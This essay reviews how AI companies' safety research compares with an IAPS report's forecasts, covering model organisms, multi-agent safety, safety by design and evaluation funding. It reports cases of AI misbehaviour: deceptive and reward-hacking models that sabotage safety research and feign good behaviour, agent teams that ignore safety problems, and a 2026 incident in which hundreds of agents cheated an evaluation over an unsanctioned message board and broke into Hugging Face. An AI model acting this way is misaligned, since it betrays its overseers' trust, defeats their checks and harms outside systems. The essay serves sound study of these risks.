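Three-quarters of the safety papers in the census come from 2025 and 2026, after the IAPS count ended, so some of the differences between the columns may also reflect changes in which research topics were popular.

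The most serious weakness is that the census leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where researchers publish much of their safety work. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for example, released their 2024 study of deliberately deceptive models as a preprint. The counts of five papers on model organisms and nine on control therefore understate the work done outside the companies, perhaps by a lot. Multi-agent safety has 45 papers, so publication elsewhere is less likely to be the only reason for its small share.

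## The three neglected categories and what companies did next

Delaney and colleagues named three categories that had few or no papers and where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much stronger: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought progress in these might be slow unless governments, philanthropists, universities or civil society stepped in. Companies have since published notable work in the first two, while the main efforts in safety by design have come from outside the companies.

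### Model organisms of misalignment

Biologists experiment on mice when experimenting on people would be too difficult or risky. AI researchers can likewise train a fairly simple model to deceive people, then study deception before it appears in a more capable system and test whether a safety technique removes it. When Hubinger and colleagues did this, their models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Such demonstrations may also help people outside the field understand the danger.

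Delaney and colleagues saw little incentive for companies to study model organisms. Customers and journalists mostly care about more immediate problems, and news of a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public without explaining why anyone had built it. Firm evidence of deception could lead to new regulation. It could also create legal liability, because a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it knew how its products might be unsafe. Since model organisms are simpler than the best models, studying them also seemed unlikely to improve products.

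The commenter sanyer, who also asked about control research under Stein-Perlman's post, objected to the point about regulation. Sanyer argued that the effect depends on what a company expects to find. If researchers struggle to produce a misaligned model, that is evidence that alignment is easier than people feared and regulation is less necessary. A company that expects this result might therefore welcome the research.

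This objection is right in principle but applies only to some experiments. Researchers who train a model to deceive will usually succeed, and their success is little evidence of whether deception would arise by accident. It is more informative to test whether a bad trait emerges when nobody has trained for it, or survives attempts to remove it. Even then, a failure to produce a misaligned model may only mean the researchers did not try hard enough, so regulators would probably give it less weight than a vivid success. The objection also doesn't address liability.

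The report acknowledged that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach, might continue regardless of its incentives, and Anthropic has. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it, and all succeeded except the one that had no access to the model's internals or training data.

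In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, ran an experiment more relevant to sanyer's objection. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage safety research and feign good behaviour, which nobody had trained it to do. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic said it had started using this method to train Claude.

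OpenAI published similar work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers trained models on wrong answers in narrow subjects, such as bad health advice, and found that the models then misbehaved on unrelated questions. They traced the change to particular features inside the models and reversed it with a small amount of further training on good answers.

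The forecast was therefore right about Anthropic, but OpenAI's paper counts against the broader expectation that companies would find the category unattractive. Delaney and colleagues also seem to have underestimated how useful the research could be, since one of these experiments changed how a company trains its main product. A handful of papers isn't enough to tell whether model organisms now make up a larger share of company research, so answering that would take a new count under the same rules.

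### Multi-agent safety

Most safety research considers one AI system at a time. When several systems interact, they may fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars collide. They may also cooperate when they shouldn't. Simple algorithms that set fuel prices already appear to have colluded, and a model assigned to supervise another model could collude with it too. Interactions can also cause unintended harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market.

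Companies and people cause problems like these too, but research on human cooperation is an imperfect guide to AI. For example, an AI system may have to deal with exact copies of itself, or it could show another system its code to prove it will keep a promise.

Delaney and colleagues thought the main obstacle to company research was the difficulty of assigning blame. A developer is plainly responsible for harm its system causes alone, but if several companies' systems cause harm by interacting, it may be unclear whose reputation should suffer or whom a regulator should hold to account. Testing such interactions could also require rivals to work together, which might raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets.

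The IAPS report also saw reasons for companies to take more interest in multi-agent safety. Companies were building increasingly autonomous agents, which would have to work safely with others. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind already sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research in this area.

By 2026 Anthropic researchers were studying teams of agents. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues describe how agents that behave well individually can still act in misaligned ways as a group. Four members of that team then investigated why. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When problems arose, the agents were more likely to ignore them, explain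 them away or treat them as another agent's responsibility.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed the largest gap between team and individual behaviour on one task and the smallest on another. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements. Having agents criticise each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help.

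*Aligning AI Teams* has four authors, two of whom work at Anthropic, but a repeat of the IAPS count might miss it because its first author is at Harvard.

Google DeepMind now also describes some of its multi-agent research as safety work. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that human-level general intelligence may first appear as a network of less capable agents that pool their skills. They propose controlled markets in which people can monitor how agents deal with one another, because methods for aligning a single model would not be enough for such a network.

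### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the control paper's lead author. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted.

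*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. They found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to make the cheating count. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

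The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that reasoned it should continue an attack because its peers were taking part. Srinivasan and colleagues found something similar in their experiments, where agents in a team took less responsibility for the result. The foundation also discusses a British government test in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate evaluation runs.

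Blame was much easier to assign here than Delaney and colleagues had expected for multi-agent failures, because OpenAI had developed all the agents. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A company that runs hundreds of its own agents together therefore has strong legal and reputational reasons to study how they behave as a group.

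The original argument still applies when the agents come from different companies. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a main agent divides up a user's request and passes the parts to specialised agents, often built by other companies. She argues that the liability rules being developed don't fit these systems because they assume a single agent. Policy is beginning to cover the subject. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, though such a principle does not settle who pays for the damage.

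The forecast for multi-agent safety has proved the least accurate of the three, at least for teams of agents from a single developer. Liability after the break-in can't fully explain this, since Shen and colleagues released their paper in April, three months before it. A more likely reason is that teams of agents can accomplish more than single agents, and companies want to sell them.

### Safety by design

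Developers judge a model safe largely by looking for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it. Delaney and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a limited set of tests can't cover every situation the model will meet. A capable model might also behave well only when it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars produced fewer emissions during official tests than on the road. Safety by design aims to give stronger reasons for confidence, usually by replacing or supplementing deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. The report describes three approaches.

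Guaranteed safe AI aims for a mathematical proof that a system's risk is below some threshold. Researchers would first state precisely which outcomes count as safe, then find proofs that certain systems meet that standard, and finally train such systems without losing too much capability. Each step is difficult. A proof is only as good as the definition of safety it uses, and nobody yet understands the reasoning of deep-learning systems well enough to prove much about them.

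Agent foundations research, which includes "Discovering Agents", is meant to let developers design systems on clearer principles. One example is work on agents that respect particular constraints while pursuing a goal, whereas an ordinary agent would pursue it as efficiently as possible.

Whole brain emulation would copy the human brain closely in software. An emulation might be more likely to share human values and ways of reasoning, which could make its behaviour easier to predict. It might also be conscious, and Delaney and colleagues warn that this would have massive ethical implications.

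Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid all three categories. The work is speculative and slow, attracts little public attention and won't improve products while larger deep-learning models keep getting better. Regulators can hardly require a breakthrough, though they might require safe designs once those designs have been shown to work. Provably safe systems may also be less capable at first, but the researchers suggest that customers might prefer a weaker system if it were safe enough to use in more places.

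A few company papers borrow from this approach without abandoning deep learning. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, surround a language model with ordinary software that controls how data can be used. This limits what an attacker can do by hiding instructions in a web page, for example. The guarantee covers the surrounding software and not the model's reasoning, so it is far from a proof that the model is safe.

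The more ambitious work has mostly relied on support from outside the companies. By 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, had committed £59 million to guaranteed safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop an AI system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own.

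ARIA funds guaranteed safe AI, so calling the whole category "neglected" may be misleading. Delaney and colleagues noted that guaranteed safe AI would receive plenty of attention even if companies ignored it. But agent foundations has lost the backing of one of its main historical supporters, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which moved away from it because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time. A funder who wants to support neglected research would need to look at each approach separately.

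### Where the report expected growth

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more research on control, honest AI, power-seeking tendencies and unlearning, but did not expect the four largest categories to shrink much. They also predicted that AI would assist with far more safety research. They gave the example of OpenAI using GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in an older model. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a more advanced version of this idea.

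Most of these forecasts are hard to test because they depend on conditions, such as good technical results in honest AI. The forecast for power-seeking depended on AI systems becoming more capable and seeking power in practice. The Hugging Face break-in may partly meet that condition, since the agents gained access to computers they had no permission to use. However, they seem to have done so more to get information about their scores than to gain lasting control.

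### The case for outside funding

Research isn't worth funding just because companies neglect it. A funder must also consider questions that the IAPS report left for later work, such as which institutions are best placed to do the research. Interpretability, for instance, is the companies' second-largest category, yet Delaney and colleagues think universities may be well suited to it, because it doesn't require the largest models and leads to publishable papers. They also think funders should often back projects that will probably fail but would be extremely valuable if they worked. This favours safety by design, unless advanced AI arrives before the research can produce useful results.

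The report said only that some categories might progress slowly without governments and philanthropists. *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, a later piece by Delaney and Guest, two of the report's authors, calls on both groups to fill those gaps. Guest also co-wrote *Who should develop which AI evaluations?*, which, according to IAPS, explores which actors are best suited to that work.

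Safety evaluations were the clearest case for outside support in the original report, because companies might design easy tests or hire lenient testers. Delaney and colleagues point out that financial auditors have sometimes been too lenient with the companies that pay them.

The same concern applies to an industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed in 2026, which would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a government agency. But the AI companies intend to set up theirs without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI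 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless its testers are independent of the companies in some other way, they will have the same reason to be lenient as a paid auditor.

Outsiders already find it difficult to judge the companies' own tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies rarely test a model both before and after adding safeguards, don't use standard methods, and often report results too vaguely to inform policy. Both tests matter because the first shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second shows how much the safeguards help. The paper recommends requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

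Companies may welcome some of this help. In research recommendations published in 2025, Anthropic asked for more high-quality tests of abilities such as original research and open-ended tasks. It also wrote that tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons should take place in secure laboratories in coordination with governments. Philanthropists could pay for the tests of general abilities, but governments are better placed to run those related to weapons.

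Other organisations make a broader case for independent funding. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* warns that companies have incentives to prefer safety work that improves their finances. Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* urges governments to support independent research because industry is unlikely to prioritise safety. ARM Fund has a stake in its conclusion because it wants to fund independent researchers, but the companies' unusually large share of papers on human feedback gives its argument some support.

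Philanthropic funding has a similar weakness. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) acknowledges that much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from it and its partner Good Ventures, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. The report's argument for supporting research outside the companies as well therefore also applies to having more than one large donor.

Some donors may decide that technical research isn't the best use of their money. In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work for Rethink Priorities, the fiscal sponsor of IAPS, and identified policy advocacy and communication as neglected. Both fall outside the technical scope of the IAPS report, but research can reduce risk only if people with power act on it.
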